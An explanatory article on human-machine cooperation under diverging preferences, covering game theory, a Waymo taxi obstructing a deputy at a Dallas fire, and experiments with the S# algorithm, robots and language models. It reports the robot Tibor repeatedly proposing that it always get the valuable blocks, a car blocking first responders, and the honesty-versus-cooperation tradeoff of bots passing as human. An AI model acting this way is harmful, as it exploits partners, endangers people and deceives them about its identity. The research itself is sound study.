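# Human-robot cooperation in safety-critical tasks when machine and human preferences diverge

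## What it means for a machine and its human partner to want different things

Human-robot cooperation is the study of tasks whose outcome depends on the actions of both a person and an automated system. The system, or machine, may be a robot arm, a driverless car, an insulin pump or a program that recommends drug doses. Its human partner may be a driver, pedestrian, firefighter, doctor or patient. Researchers often start from the case in which the two share a single goal and only have to coordinate their actions. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) treats this case as particularly easy and also uncommon, because real relationships almost always mix common and conflicting interests. Even a small conflict can matter a great deal in safety-critical work, where a mistake can injure or kill.

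One such conflict occurred in Dallas in late May 2026, after a gas explosion and fire destroyed much of an apartment complex in the Oak Cliff area and killed three people. While fire crews were arriving, a deputy constable, Jonathan Banda, found an empty driverless taxi standing sideways in the street. Banda told the car to go forward and reached in for the steering wheel, and the car connected him to a remote assistant employed by its operator, Waymo. More than 30 seconds later, the assistant said the system seemed to have an issue. Banda offered to move the car himself, but the assistant first wanted an agency name and badge number. According to KERA News' *Oak Cliff apartment explosion first responder was blocked by a Waymo* (2026), the exchange took about three and a half minutes and ended with Banda driving the car out of the way. Waymo says the car was partway through a three-point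 turn, was yielding to passing traffic, and left the street clear for other vehicles throughout. The two accounts may be compatible, because a car that waits for a gap in traffic is driving well by ordinary standards but can still be too slow for a deputy who hears sirens and needs the road cleared immediately.

### Objectives, preferences and games

A machine's objective is what its makers built or trained it to achieve, including its safety limits, which are bounds on its actions that the human partner cannot change in normal use. A person's preferences are their ranking of the possible outcomes, including how much risk they accept for a gain. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, represents both with a utility function, which assigns higher numbers (payoffs) to higher-ranked outcomes. The machine need not want anything in the human sense. The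 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* traces to the economist Paul Samuelson a definition of utility as whatever an agent's behavior suggests it consistently acts to make more probable. Theorists like this definition because it applies equally well to a person, a bee or a firm, and it also applies to a braking program.

Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, give an example small enough to work through by hand. Two cars each choose between a motorway and a beachfront road. The motorway is worth 6 and the beachfront 2, but if both cars choose the same road, congestion costs each of them 3 on the motorway or 2 on the beachfront. In the original, machines drive both cars. If a person with the same payoffs takes the wheel of one of them, the numbers stay as they are (the machine's payoff comes first in each cell):

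| | Human driver takes motorway | Human driver takes beachfront |
|---|---|---|
| Machine takes motorway | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| Machine takes beachfront | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

Each side scores higher by taking the motorway, whatever the other does. It gets 3 rather than 2 if the other is on the motorway, and 6 rather than 0 if not. So both take it and each score 3. Neither can gain by switching alone, which makes this pair of choices a Nash equilibrium. It is the only one in this table, though many games have several.

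An efficient outcome is one that cannot be improved for one side without making the other worse off. On a single day, 3 each is efficient, since every other cell leaves somebody with less. Things change if the two make the trip every morning. They are then in a repeated game, in which the same players face the same choice again and again and can respond to what the other did before. By taking turns on the motorway they would get 6 and 2 on alternate days, an average of 4 each, and 3 each is no longer efficient. Taking turns is cooperation in the sense that matters for the cases below: acting so that both sides do better than if each pursued only its own immediate gain. It can last if each expects that skipping a turn on the beachfront would bring the congestion back for good, and if each cares enough about later days. (Averaging also requires the sizes of the numbers to mean something, and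 not only their order.)

Coordination is narrower and means settling on compatible actions when several would work, such as who takes the motorway on the first day. It can fail even where interests coincide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a game in which two players get 10 each if both pick their first option, 1 each if both pick their second, and nothing if they mismatch. Both matches are Nash equilibria, and the definition alone gives no reason to expect the better one. In games like Chicken, the players have to coordinate while their interests also conflict, because each would rather that the other gave way.

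The table describes a general-sum game, in which the players' interests are neither identical nor wholly opposed. Such games are the norm. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) note that two players with two options each can face 144 distinct games, distinguished only by how each player ranks the four outcomes, and that the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. They believe that pure conflict is also rare in real situations, though a count of possible games doesn't show how often each occurs.

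### Four sources of divergence

A machine's objective can differ from a person's preferences for at least four reasons. An outside observer can easily confuse these reasons, but they require different fixes.

A machine may do something nobody wanted because its makers specified its objective badly. In 2024, Waymo's cars honked at one another through the night in a San Francisco parking lot, as early as four in the morning. The company had programmed them to honk when another car came too close while reversing. This was a sensible precaution on a street, but in a lot full of reversing robotaxis the cars honked far more often than Waymo had expected, according to IBTimes UK's *Driverless Electric Cars Spotted Pulling Out of Parking Spaces*, and a software update reduced the noise. The fix was simple because the company and the neighbors didn't really disagree.

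The problem is harder when the machine and the person pursue the same goals but weight them differently. Whiting, Gautam and colleagues (2020), in *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation*, observe that many algorithms look almost exclusively for efficient solutions with high expected payoffs, while people also respond to risk and fairness. In the road table, the partner who takes the beachfront first earns 2 that day instead of 3. If the other returns the favor the next day, the first partner earns 8 over the two days instead of 6. If the other does not, and both are back on the motorway, the first partner earns 5. A machine that maximizes its expected payoff will go first whenever it puts the chance of a return above one in three. A person who feels each point lost as strongly as two points gained will go first only if the chance is above one in two. If both put the chance at 40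 percent, the machine will go first and the person will hold back, even though neither has made an error, and more data would not bring them to agree.

In other cases a third party has set the objective. The maker of a driverless car decides how long it waits before edging forward, and the remote assistant in Dallas who asked for a badge number was presumably following a company procedure. Legislators also shape objectives by penalizing certain outcomes. Starting in July 2028, a California law will penalize robotaxi companies whose vehicles block first responders for more than 30 minutes in an emergency, according to Engadget's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*. A fire crew would presumably tolerate a much shorter delay. Hospitals can also set the objective when they choose a dosing program's limits. The doctor or patient then has to work with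 an objective that someone else chose, perhaps for defensible reasons such as liability or the care of other patients, and arguing with the machine is of little use.

Finally, the machine and its human partner may differ only in the information they have. In FOX 35 Orlando's *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion*, Gopal Gupta, who co-directs an AI center at the University of Texas at Dallas, explained the Oak Cliff case by saying that a car that does not recognize its situation often just stops. On that reading, the car had no representation of a fire crew that needed to pass, so it was not giving the crew's passage a lower value than Banda did. Jonathan Morrison, who heads the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), took a similar view of driverless cars at emergency scenes generally. In a July 2026 letter quoted by Carrier Management (2026),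 he called the inability to detect and respond to such scenes a "functional insufficiency", a term that describes a defect rather than a difference in priorities.

Behavior alone often cannot separate this last source from the others. If we infer an agent's utility from what it does, a car that stops out of ignorance looks just like one that stops because its makers prized caution. Comparing several incidents can help. Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break* describes a car that, in November 2026, tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on a Bay Area freeway. A fixed taste for caution would not easily explain why this car looked too pushy and the other too timid. A failure to understand what the officers were doing might explain both, although nobody has established the cause in either case. A more direct test is to give both sides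 the same information. If they then agree, the objective was not at fault.

### Control problems and cooperation problems

So far, the human partner has been whoever shares the task with the machine. Often the machine is also supposed to serve someone, whom economists call the principal, and this may be a different person. Sourbut and colleagues study delegation games, in which several principals each hand all decisions to a machine and the machines then interact. They distinguish two ways this can go wrong.

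A control problem arises when a machine fails to act in line with its principal's preferences. In the full version of the road example, machines drive both cars and the passengers have their own payoffs. Following the table above, both cars take the motorway, which gives the passengers 2 and 3. But the first passenger likes the scenery, and if the first car had taken the beachfront, the passengers would have received 4 and 6. This is a failure of alignment, which is how closely the machine's preferences match the principal's. A control problem can also be a failure of capability, since a car with exactly the right objective may miscalculate the route. Sourbut and colleagues measure capability by where the machine's choice falls between the worst and the best payoff it could have obtained, given what the others did. A machine can therefore score high on capability even when its objective differs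 from its principal's.

A cooperation problem can remain even when every machine serves its principal perfectly. If the passengers' payoffs are exactly those in the table, each car is aligned with its passenger, but both cars still take the motorway and the passengers average 3 when 4 was available. Sourbut and colleagues prove that in some games with two players and two options each, control is perfect and there is only one Nash equilibrium, yet the principals can fall arbitrarily far short of the best achievable result. Better obedience cannot close this gap. The machines would need objectives that overlap more, or the means to plan and communicate to reach a joint solution.

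Dafoe and colleagues make a similar distinction between "vertical" coordination, which is between a machine and the person with authority over it, and "horizontal" coordination, which is among several parties whose preferences all count. Both schemes need some adjustment for roads and hospital wards. In a delegation game only the machines act, whereas a pedestrian can step off the curb and a doctor can ignore the machine's advice. It also matters whom the machine serves. An insulin pump serves the patient who wears it, so a conflict between them over the dose is at least partly a control problem. Banda was never the taxi's principal, so the car could have done exactly what Waymo wanted and still been in the way.

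### Why safety-critical work raises the stakes

The repeated game offers a slow remedy. Two commuters can put up with a few congested mornings while they work out a system of turns, and if one cheats, the other can retaliate the next day. A deputy and a taxi that meet once outside a burning building have no later chance to retaliate, and three and a half minutes is a long time to negotiate. In an appeal to the industry in NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*, Morrison says that every second counts for paramedics and firefighters, which is why human drivers who impede them face fines and even jail.

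Average outcomes are a reasonable guide when later gains can make up for losses, but a poor one when someone could die, because no later gain can compensate the person who died. A person who refuses a potentially fatal gamble may therefore be reasoning well, even if the gamble looks favorable on average. A machine that treats the refusal as a mistake to work around has the wrong model of its partner.

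The harm may also fall on people who chose neither side's objective, such as those trapped in a building or a patient in an ambulance behind a stalled car. The payoff table includes payoffs only for the two players, so they could reach an outcome that is efficient for both of them and terrible for everyone else. This is one argument for letting regulators set part of the objective, even though doing so adds a source of divergence.

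### Two groups of barriers

Whiting and colleagues describe two groups of obstacles to cooperation when preferences diverge. One is the attitudes people bring to machines. The researchers cite earlier experiments in which people lied and cheated more when they believed they were dealing with a machine, and cooperated with it less than with another person. Such attitudes can spoil a partnership even if the machine plays flawlessly.

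The other group concerns the machine's own strategic behavior. Most learning methods adjust a strategy step by step in whatever direction raises the payoff. This has produced excellent players of chess, Go and poker, where one side's gain is the other's loss. In repeated general-sum games, the same methods often produce shortsighted, uncooperative play. Whiting and colleagues attribute this to the partner adapting at the same time, which keeps changing the best reply, and to the existence of many equilibria. In the road table, a learner that follows each day's payoff will take the motorway every day, because the motorway has the higher payoff that day whatever the partner does, and it will never discover taking turns.

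The field's habits may have contributed. In 2020, Dafoe and colleagues found that machine learning and reinforcement learning papers directed around 10 to 15 percent of their citations of multi-agent research to work on purely conflicting interests, compared with 2 percent for economics papers.

Telling the two groups apart takes some care, because a person who refuses to cooperate may be reacting to the machine's moves or to the fact that it is a machine. Whiting and colleagues tried to separate these causes by hiding the machine's identity in a block-sharing game, and the machine's strategy appeared to matter more than its identity.

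## A robot and a person dividing blocks

Whiting and colleagues call their block-sharing game the Block Dilemma. Players can cooperate in two ways, one that offers a high reward but requires trust and one that offers a lower reward but requires very little trust. A person and a machine can therefore both be ready to cooperate and still end up in conflict, because each is attempting a different kind of cooperation.

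The game uses nine blocks, which are squares, triangles and circles in three colors each. Two players take turns picking blocks until each has three, and player 1 always picks first. Every block has a value in cents. Three blocks form a valid set if they all have the same shape, all have the same color, or have nothing in common. A valid set earns its owner the sum of the three values. An invalid set costs its owner a quarter of that sum, so an invalid set totaling 80 cents means a loss of 20 cents.

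The squares make the most valuable set. If one player collects all three, the other can still make a valid set from the triangles but earns far less. In what Whiting and colleagues call Efficient Cooperation, the players take turns, with one getting the squares and the other the triangles, then swapping the next round. In Aloof Cooperation, both players take a reasonably good set every round and mostly avoid interfering with each other.

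In *Cooperating with Machines*, Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2017) scored an earlier version of the game in points. An even split gave each player 18 points a round. When one player took all the squares, that player got 40 and the other got 10, so players who took turns doing this averaged 25.

One player has to leave the squares to the other first, which is risky. Suppose two players would otherwise split evenly for 15 rounds and collect 270 points each. If one gives up the squares in round 1 and the other returns the favor from then on, the generous player finishes with 360. If the other player takes the squares again in round 2 and both then fall back on the even split, the generous player finishes with 254. Giving up the squares therefore raises the player's expected score if the chance that the other returns the favor is above about 15 percent. But this calculation assumes that a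 failed attempt does no lasting damage. The partner may instead mistake generosity for weakness and keep taking the squares, or the two may start to spoil each other's sets, which costs both players money.

### How people played with each other

Whiting and colleagues first had 20 pairs of people play 15 rounds for real money, without telling them how long the game would last. Ten pairs could talk freely. The other ten had to stay silent, and blinders on the table hid their faces from each other.

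The silent pairs seldom fought, and one player seldom hogged the squares, but no silent pair took turns with them. All their cooperation was aloof, and they earned an average of $0.67 a round. The players who could talk earned $1.08. They cooperated in more rounds, and many of them found the better form of cooperation, often from the first round.

Talking helped the players agree on plans and understand each other's moves. In one pair, player 2 suggested alternating between squares and triangles, while player 1 wanted to alternate between the red and the blue blocks, and they worked out together which plan would earn more. Another pair adopted the red and blue plan before the first round and kept to it throughout, because player 2 never checked player 1's arithmetic. In a third pair, player 1 realized that picking first made it possible to take the squares every time, and did so for three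 rounds after the two had discussed taking turns. Player 2 asked in a friendly way whether retaliation would be a good strategy, then tried it in round 6, which left both without a valid set. They alternated from round 7 on. If player 2 had retaliated without talking, player 1 would have had to guess whether the move was a warning, a mistake or spite.

Whiting and colleagues explain the silent players' choice mainly by risk. Without talking, neither player can easily confirm that the other has noticed the better plan, settle who goes first, or find out whether a favor will be returned. This is plausible, but the silent pairs' moves also fit other explanations. Taking turns is fair over two rounds but very unequal within each one, so a person who dislikes falling behind even briefly would also avoid it. Some players may not have noticed that taking turns would earn them more. A machine would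 need to respond differently in each case, by reassuring players who are worried about the risk, quickly returning the favor to those who dislike falling behind, and briefly explaining the plan to those who haven't noticed it.

### How S# chooses a strategy

Whiting and colleagues used an algorithm called S# (pronounced "S sharp") to play the machine's side of the game. Crandall and colleagues had built it by adding speech to an older algorithm, S++, and the two are identical without communication. Both are expert algorithms, meaning they compute a set of complete strategies from the rules of the game and then learn from experience which one to follow.

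The strategies in the set, written E, treat a partner in very different ways. One plays the best reply to the partner's past moves, which in the Block Dilemma usually leads to Aloof Cooperation. The maximin strategy secures the highest payoff the machine can guarantee itself even against a hostile partner. Several others aim at efficient outcomes in which the machine always takes the squares (the researchers call this bullying), takes turns with the partner in getting them, or always leaves them to the partner. S# combines these plans with a threat to punish a partner who departs from them.

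In each round t, the algorithm compares two quantities. The potential of a strategy eⱼ, written ρⱼ(t), is the payoff per round that the strategy could bring if the partner went along with it. The aspiration level, α(t), is the average payoff per round that the algorithm treats as achievable. S# keeps only those strategies whose potential is at least as high as the aspiration level:

E(t) = {eⱼ ∈ E : ρⱼ(t) ≥ α(t)}

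It follows one strategy from this reduced set and then moves the aspiration level toward its actual earnings. If it has followed a strategy for m rounds and earned R per round on average, the new level is

α(t + m) = λᵐ α(t) + (1 − λᵐ) R

where λ is a number between 0 and 1, and a higher λ makes the level move more slowly. Disappointing earnings lower the level, which lets more modest strategies back into the set.

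The points from the earlier version of the game show what this does to the safe compromise. Suppose the aspiration level starts at 25, the average from taking turns:

| Strategy | Points per round if the partner goes along | Still in the set at an aspiration level of 25? |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the squares | 40 | Yes |
| Take turns with the squares | 25 | Yes |
| Settle for the even split | 18 | No |
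| Always leave the squares to the partner | 10 | No |

The even split drops out, although it is where silent people most readily meet. It can return only when the aspiration level has fallen to 18. If λ is 0.9 and a stubborn partner holds the machine to 10 points a round, that takes six rounds. If the two fight and the machine earns nothing, it takes four. The starting level and λ are only illustrative, but six rounds would be 40 percent of a 15-round game, and by then the partner has formed an opinion of the machine. (There is one exception. The version that Whiting and colleagues used plays its best reply in round 1 by default, so the safe compromise can turn up in the first two rounds.)

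The selection rule doesn't account for risk or fairness. A strategy's potential is the payoff it earns if the partner conforms, with no discount for the chance that the partner won't. Always taking the squares has the highest potential, so it remains an option at any aspiration level that at least one strategy meets.

The rule uses a high aspiration level to keep the algorithm from settling too early for a mediocre payoff, as the shortsighted learner in the road example did. Crandall and colleagues compared 25 algorithms across the 144 two-player, two-option games, pairing them with one another for 100, 1,000 and 50,000 rounds. Only S++ ranked near the top on all six performance measures at every length. It also learned to cooperate within relatively few rounds, while many learning algorithms need thousands. However, its partners were all algorithms, which do not resent a few rounds of bullying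 as a person might.

With speech, S# also announces its intentions, using phrases from a fixed list, and takes account of its partner's proposals. When the partner proposes a plan, S# considers only strategies that both fit the plan and meet the aspiration level. If no strategy does both, it chooses as if the partner had proposed nothing. With the numbers in the table, a proposal to take turns would immediately determine its choice, while a proposal to split evenly would have no effect.

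### S# with people, with and without messages

Crandall and colleagues tested their algorithms on 220 people in three studies. In the last study, 66 volunteers played three repeated games with each other and with S#, through a computer interface that hid who or what their partner was. The games were the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and the Alternator Game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player earns more by defecting (refusing to cooperate) whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. In some conditions, the players could exchange messages from a fixed list at the start of each round.

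Without messages, cooperation was infrequent between two people and between a person and S#. Messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation in both pairings. Many participants could not tell S# from a human player, but S# sent more threats and hostile remarks than people did, and less praise.

Two copies of the S# algorithm cooperated more than two people did, or a person and S#. Crandall and colleagues attribute this to two human habits. Many players stopped cooperating after cooperation was established, which nearly always lost them money, and a sizable share did not do what they had said they would. The researchers estimate that human pairs would have done almost as well as pairs of S# if people had kept cooperating and followed through on what they said as consistently as the algorithm did.

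So far, silence seems to be an obstacle for everyone, not just between people and machines, but this depends on what counts as cooperation. Crandall and colleagues count only the Nash bargaining solution, a standard definition of the best fair compromise between two players. In their block game, that solution is taking turns with the squares. Two people who quietly settle for 18 points each in every round would count as having failed, even though they never quarrel and both make money. Whiting and colleagues counted this safe compromise as cooperation too, which let them see that people manage well with each other in silence.

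### Tibor

Before pairing the bot with people, Whiting and colleagues ran it against itself, in 40 pairings that could communicate and 40 that could not. The bots often ended up taking turns, even when they could not communicate. Aloof Cooperation almost never occurred. The bots took somewhat longer than people to settle into a pattern, and it was more common than among people for one bot to keep the squares for itself round after round, particularly without communication. In one pairing, the second bot took the squares in the first two rounds, the two fought in round 3, and they took turns for the remaining 12 rounds.

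The next 45 participants played against a Sawyer robot arm named Tibor, which had a gripper for moving blocks, a microphone, a speaker and a screen that displayed a face. S# chose its moves. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four conditions by switching two groups of signals on or off. Strategy signals were spoken proposals and statements of what Tibor expected from its partner. "Personal touch" signals were facial expressions, blinking, eyes that followed the person, and remarks about feelings. People always picked first, and in every condition they could speak to Tibor using a fixed set of phrases.

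When Tibor gave no signals, it and its partner cooperated in only about 25 percent of rounds, and just three of twelve pairs took turns for two or more rounds in a row. In many rounds they fought and both lost money. The cooperation rate was more than twice as high in each of the other conditions. When Tibor voiced its strategy, people's earnings rose from $0.46 to $0.76 a round, and the robot's rose from $0.76 to $1.04.

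Of the 45 participants, 36 proposed taking turns or agreed to it at some point. But only 12 made it their first proposal, and 39 also proposed something else, most often a version of the safe compromise. Under the selection rule, proposing a safe compromise would have had little effect early in the game, because no strategy consistent with it meets the aspiration level. A cautious person who opened with a modest offer may have concluded that the robot was ignoring them.

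When Tibor gave either kind of signal, 23 of the 28 pairs in which the person suggested taking turns eventually did so. With the silent robot, three of eight did. The failures did not all have the same cause. One person suggested taking turns and tried to do it, but the robot kept going for the squares. Two others suggested it but refused to give up the squares when the robot's turn came, which led to frequent fighting. A fourth went for a mixed set just when the robot was leaving the squares free, and a fifth suggested taking turns only in the last round.

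Speech also did little to make the robot fair. In 12 of the 22 games with strategy signals, Tibor proposed that it should always get the squares, making the proposal 32 times in all. People asked for the same privilege in four games. Across all conditions, the robot earned $0.90 a round and its human partners earned $0.61. Both sides gained from communication, so by that measure alone the talking robot was a success. A person who cares about equal treatment might still object that the robot used speech to justify a larger share for itself.

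Personal touch without spoken proposals raised cooperation significantly over the silent condition, even though the same algorithm was choosing the blocks, so the machine's strategy alone does not easily explain the result. The effect on turn-taking was weaker and only marginally significant. Tibor's face may simply have made people friendlier. But the researchers had matched its expressions to the internal state of S#, so people may have learned something useful about what the robot had expected from an angry face after a spoiled round. The experiment can't separate these two possibilities.

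### Was the strategy to blame?

Silent people cooperated with each other but not with a silent robot. The two experiments differed in other ways too. In the robot experiment, the partner was visibly a machine, the person was allowed to speak to it, and the machine played a different strategy. The result therefore may not mean that people dislike cooperating with robots.

Whiting and colleagues therefore repeated the silent human condition with 10 new participants and one change. The second player was a member of the research team who picked whatever blocks S# dictated, and the participants did not know this. If people had failed to cooperate with Tibor only because it was a robot, these games should have looked like the ones between two ordinary people.

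These games looked much like the games against the silent robot. Fights were significantly more common than between two ordinary players (p = 0.014, meaning chance alone would produce a difference this large about once in 70 tries). Cooperation was also less common, but that difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.087). The participants earned about half as much as people who played with another ordinary person.

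This is fairly good evidence that the algorithm's way of playing is enough to cause trouble, since the participants had no robot in front of them to dislike. It is much weaker evidence that the robot's identity made no difference. Whiting and colleagues compared the disguised games with the robot games by inspecting the outcomes, and with 10 people in one group and 12 in the other, they could easily have missed a moderate effect of identity. The reverse experiment, in which a robot plays as cautiously as people do, is missing. If people fought with that robot too, it would show that attitudes matter. Whiting and colleagues say that their results do not rule out a contribution from the partner's identity or from the different rules on speaking. Experiments designed to measure the effect of identity, covered in the next section, do find one.

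These results come from one game, one robot and one algorithm. Whiting and colleagues expect other algorithms that maximize expected payoff to have similar trouble, because people weigh risks differently from benefits. That prediction is reasonable, but S# may have made the problem worse because, unusually, it initially rules out any outcome below its aspiration level. An algorithm that maximized its expected payoff using an accurate estimate of how silent people behave might well have accepted the even split in the first round, because that estimate would have shown that nothing better was likely.

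### Two remedies and their costs

Whiting and colleagues discuss one remedy, which is to build a detailed model of human behavior and have the machine choose its best response to that model. In the Block Dilemma, such a machine would settle for the safe compromise when the players cannot talk. Because it takes human caution as given, it may never reach the more profitable outcome. In the points version, each player would then earn 18 points a round instead of 25. The model also has to be accurate. Researchers can fit one to data from a particular situation, but building one that works in arbitrary situations remains extremely difficult.

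Alternatively, the machine could keep looking for efficient outcomes and try to make them more attractive and believable to its partner. The results with Tibor suggest that this can work, since both sides earned more when the robot explained itself. However, it requires a channel of communication and time to use it, and it gives the machine influence over what its partner agrees to. Whiting and colleagues would have the machine press for the riskier outcome only "when warranted", but it is hard to settle who should decide that. Such persuasion would be harder to defend if the person risked an injury and the machine risked nothing than if the person stood to lose only a few cents.

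A third possibility is to make the machine better at noticing when a strategy doesn't suit its partner. Pedersen and Crandall (2023), in *AlegAATr the Bandit*, developed an algorithm that tracks whether the assumptions behind each of its strategies hold, such as that a partner will respond to punishment by cooperating. It uses these checks to correct its forecast of what the strategy will earn, which addresses the gap in S#'s notion of potential. In simulated 20-round games, including the Block Dilemma, it earned more than S++ overall. But it still opens the Block Dilemma by demanding the squares, and it played only algorithms in these games, so its effect on a wary human partner is unknown. Nobody appears to have repeated the four original studies with new human players.

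### Partners that can talk freely

S# can only say sentences from a list. More recent experiments use large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text and can hold an open conversation, but these models have trouble taking turns.

In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), Akata, Schulz and colleagues tested GPT-4 in a game called the Battle of the Sexes. Two players each choose one of two options, and they score only if their choices match. If both choose the first option, one player gets 10 points and the other gets 7. If both choose the second, the payoffs are reversed. People often solve this by alternating between the options. When GPT-4 played against a program that alternated, it chose its own favorite every time, so the two matched in only half the rounds. Over ten rounds, this earns GPT-4 50 points, compared with 85 if it had taken turns.

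GPT-4's failure differs from that of S#, which has turn-taking in its set of strategies from the start. Akata and colleagues confirmed that GPT-4 could predict its partner's pattern of moves but didn't act on the prediction. When they had it state a prediction before choosing, coordination improved, including with human partners. Human players paired with the prompted version were also more likely to believe they were playing with a person.

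Newer models differ widely in how well they coordinate. *FAIRGAME* (2025) had language models play the same kind of game against one another. By the final rounds, Claude 3.5 Sonnet coordinated almost perfectly and GPT-4o moderately, while Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated. A person who has learned what to expect from one model may therefore misjudge another.

*Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) is the most direct test of conversation with a human partner. In it, 234 people played repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas, most of them against GPT-5.2 and the rest against another person. Each player earned 30 points if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 37 and the other player earned nothing. After every round, the game had an 80 percent chance of continuing. People who could not communicate with the model cooperated in 49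 percent of rounds. Those who chatted with it once, before the first round, cooperated in 84 percent, and chatting before every round raised that by less than one percentage point.

When the players could not chat, GPT-5.2 cooperated in the first round of nearly every game, while only 50 to 65 percent of people did. When cooperation broke down in these silent games, the person had defected first in 99.6 percent of cases. Whiting and colleagues found that a silent machine with an aggressive strategy causes fights. These games show that a friendly strategy is not enough either, because people cannot tell that a silent partner means to cooperate until it does. GPT-5.2 nearly always punished a defection in the silent games, and in more than half of those cases it kept punishing until the game ended.

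The size of the chat effect should be interpreted with some caution. Anwar and Georgalos ran the two chat conditions with GPT-5.2 in Lancaster and the silent condition in Birmingham, because they had run out of participants in Lancaster. They expect no difference between the two student populations, but the design cannot rule one out. They also had no silent condition with two people, so the study does not show whether silence hurts cooperation with the model more than it hurts cooperation between people.

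When everyone could chat before every round, people cooperated about 8 points more with GPT-5.2 than with another person, but the difference was borderline significant and had faded by the last three games. By contrast, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) found that cooperation and coordination fall when ChatGPT makes the partner's decisions.

The Prisoner's Dilemma is also easier than the Block Dilemma in one respect. With these payoffs, the efficient outcome gives both players the same amount in every round, so they need only agree to cooperate and then keep their word. Participants, including the model, kept 94 to 98 percent of their conditional promises to cooperate. In the Block Dilemma, the players must also agree on who gets the squares first, and the other player must then accept the poorer set and wait a round to find out whether the first player keeps the promise.

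## How people treat a partner they know is a machine

Whiting and colleagues could not fully separate the effect of a machine's identity from the effect of its strategy. In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) separated the two by lying to about half of their participants. They recruited 698 people online to play at least 50 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Half played with another person and half with S++, the algorithm that also chose Tibor's moves when the robot was silent. The researchers told some participants in each half the truth about their partner and told the others the opposite. Any difference in how people treated the same kind of partner under the two labels must therefore have started with the label.

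Labeling a partner as a bot made no detectable difference to cooperation in the first round. From the second round through the 50th, people cooperated less with a supposed bot, whether it had just cooperated or defected. The gap was about ten percentage points.

A bot that passed as a person got more cooperation than a real person did, mainly because cooperation between people declined over the game while the bot kept it steady. The bot lost this advantage when people knew it was a bot. It then got less cooperation than a partner known to be human, and drew level only late in the game, after cooperation between people had fallen. The operator of such a machine therefore faces a conflict between being honest about it and getting people to cooperate with it.

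Part of the gap in cooperation may come from how S++ reacts to people's prejudice against bots. Its aspiration level fell further when people knew they were playing with a bot, which made it less likely to try for mutual cooperation. If people cooperate less early on, the pair can therefore get stuck without cooperating. But people also cooperated less with human partners who were labelled as bots, so the algorithm's reaction doesn't explain the whole gap.

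Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues told another 190 people that they were playing with a bot and that, according to the data, they would do better if they treated it like a human. These participants behaved much like those who had not been given the advice.

### Exploitation without distrust

People might cooperate less with a machine because they expect it to be selfish, or because they expect it to cooperate and see a chance to take advantage of it. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) reports nine experiments, with 1,975 participants in total, designed to tell these explanations apart. Each participant played a game once, with either an anonymous person or an AI agent, so nobody had a reputation to protect. In most of the games, participants also predicted what their partner would do.

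The Trust game shows the difference most clearly. The first player can end the game, which gives both players 30 points, or trust the second player with the decision. The second player then chooses between 70 points each and an outcome that gives the second player 100 and the first player nothing. A point was worth two cents. The table shows the results of the first four experiments, in percent:

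| Game | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with the AI | Expected a person to cooperate | Expected the AI to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 74 | 78 | 56 | 55 |
| Trust, second player | 75 | 34 | 79 | 83 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 49 | 36 | 59 | 52 |
| Chicken | 69 | 56 | 67 | 70 |
| Stag Hunt | 86 | 80 | 78 | 79 |

In every game, people expected about as much cooperation from the AI as from a person. First players trusted the AI as readily as they trusted a person, but second players were less than half as likely to repay the AI as to repay a person. Distrust can't explain this difference, because second players already knew that the AI had trusted them and did not have to predict its choice.

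The Stag Hunt tests whether people simply want to beat machines. Both players get 100 points if both cooperate. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 50 and leaves the other with nothing, so coming out ahead means giving up 50 points. Few people did this, and the small difference between human and AI partners was not statistically significant. People withheld cooperation from the AI when doing so earned them more, and otherwise treated it much like a person.

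The last experiment used a new game in which the partner could cooperate only out of kindness, since cooperating meant taking a risk with no prospect of gain. The participant then chose between splitting the money equally and keeping all of it. Of the participants who received this favor from a person, 43 percent split the money, compared with 22 percent of those who received it from an AI. The people who kept everything felt significantly less guilty if their partner was an AI.

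The gap in the Trust game is very large, but the evidence from the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken is weaker. The gaps in those two games were significant in one-sided tests and would narrowly have missed the usual threshold in two-sided ones. When Karpus and colleagues repeated two of the games with different descriptions of the AI, people still exploited it in the Trust game. In Chicken, more people cooperated with it than before, which the researchers attribute partly to weaker exploitation and partly to greater caution during the COVID-19 pandemic. The Chicken results matter because that game most resembles two cars meeting where only one can pass.

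A machine could overcome distrust by proving reliable, but when people exploit it because they expect it to be kind, each proof of its reliability makes exploiting it safer. Karpus and colleagues warn that publicly promising benevolent AI could therefore backfire. In LMU Munich's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI*, Ophelia Deroy, the study's senior author, says that if nobody lets driverless cars into traffic, they will cause jams of their own. Drivers who cut in front of robotaxis, discussed in the next section, may be an early sign of this.

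It is less clear why people feel entitled to do this. They do not seem to treat machines like members of a rival group, from whom they usually expect less cooperation. Karpus and colleagues suggest that people may see a person's cooperation as a sacrifice that deserves a return, but see a machine's cooperation as something it was built to do. A simpler possible explanation is that taking money from an AI doesn't seem to hurt anyone.

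### The same games in Japan

In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (2025), Karpus, Shirai and colleagues had 600 people in Japan play the Trust game and the Prisoner's Dilemma, and compared them with the 604 Americans from the earlier study. The instructions differed only in language and currency.

In the Trust game, 66 percent of Japanese second players repaid a person's trust and 56 percent repaid an AI's. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Japanese participants cooperated with people 41 percent of the time and with the AI 42 percent of the time. Their average guilt about exploiting an AI was 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7 among Americans.

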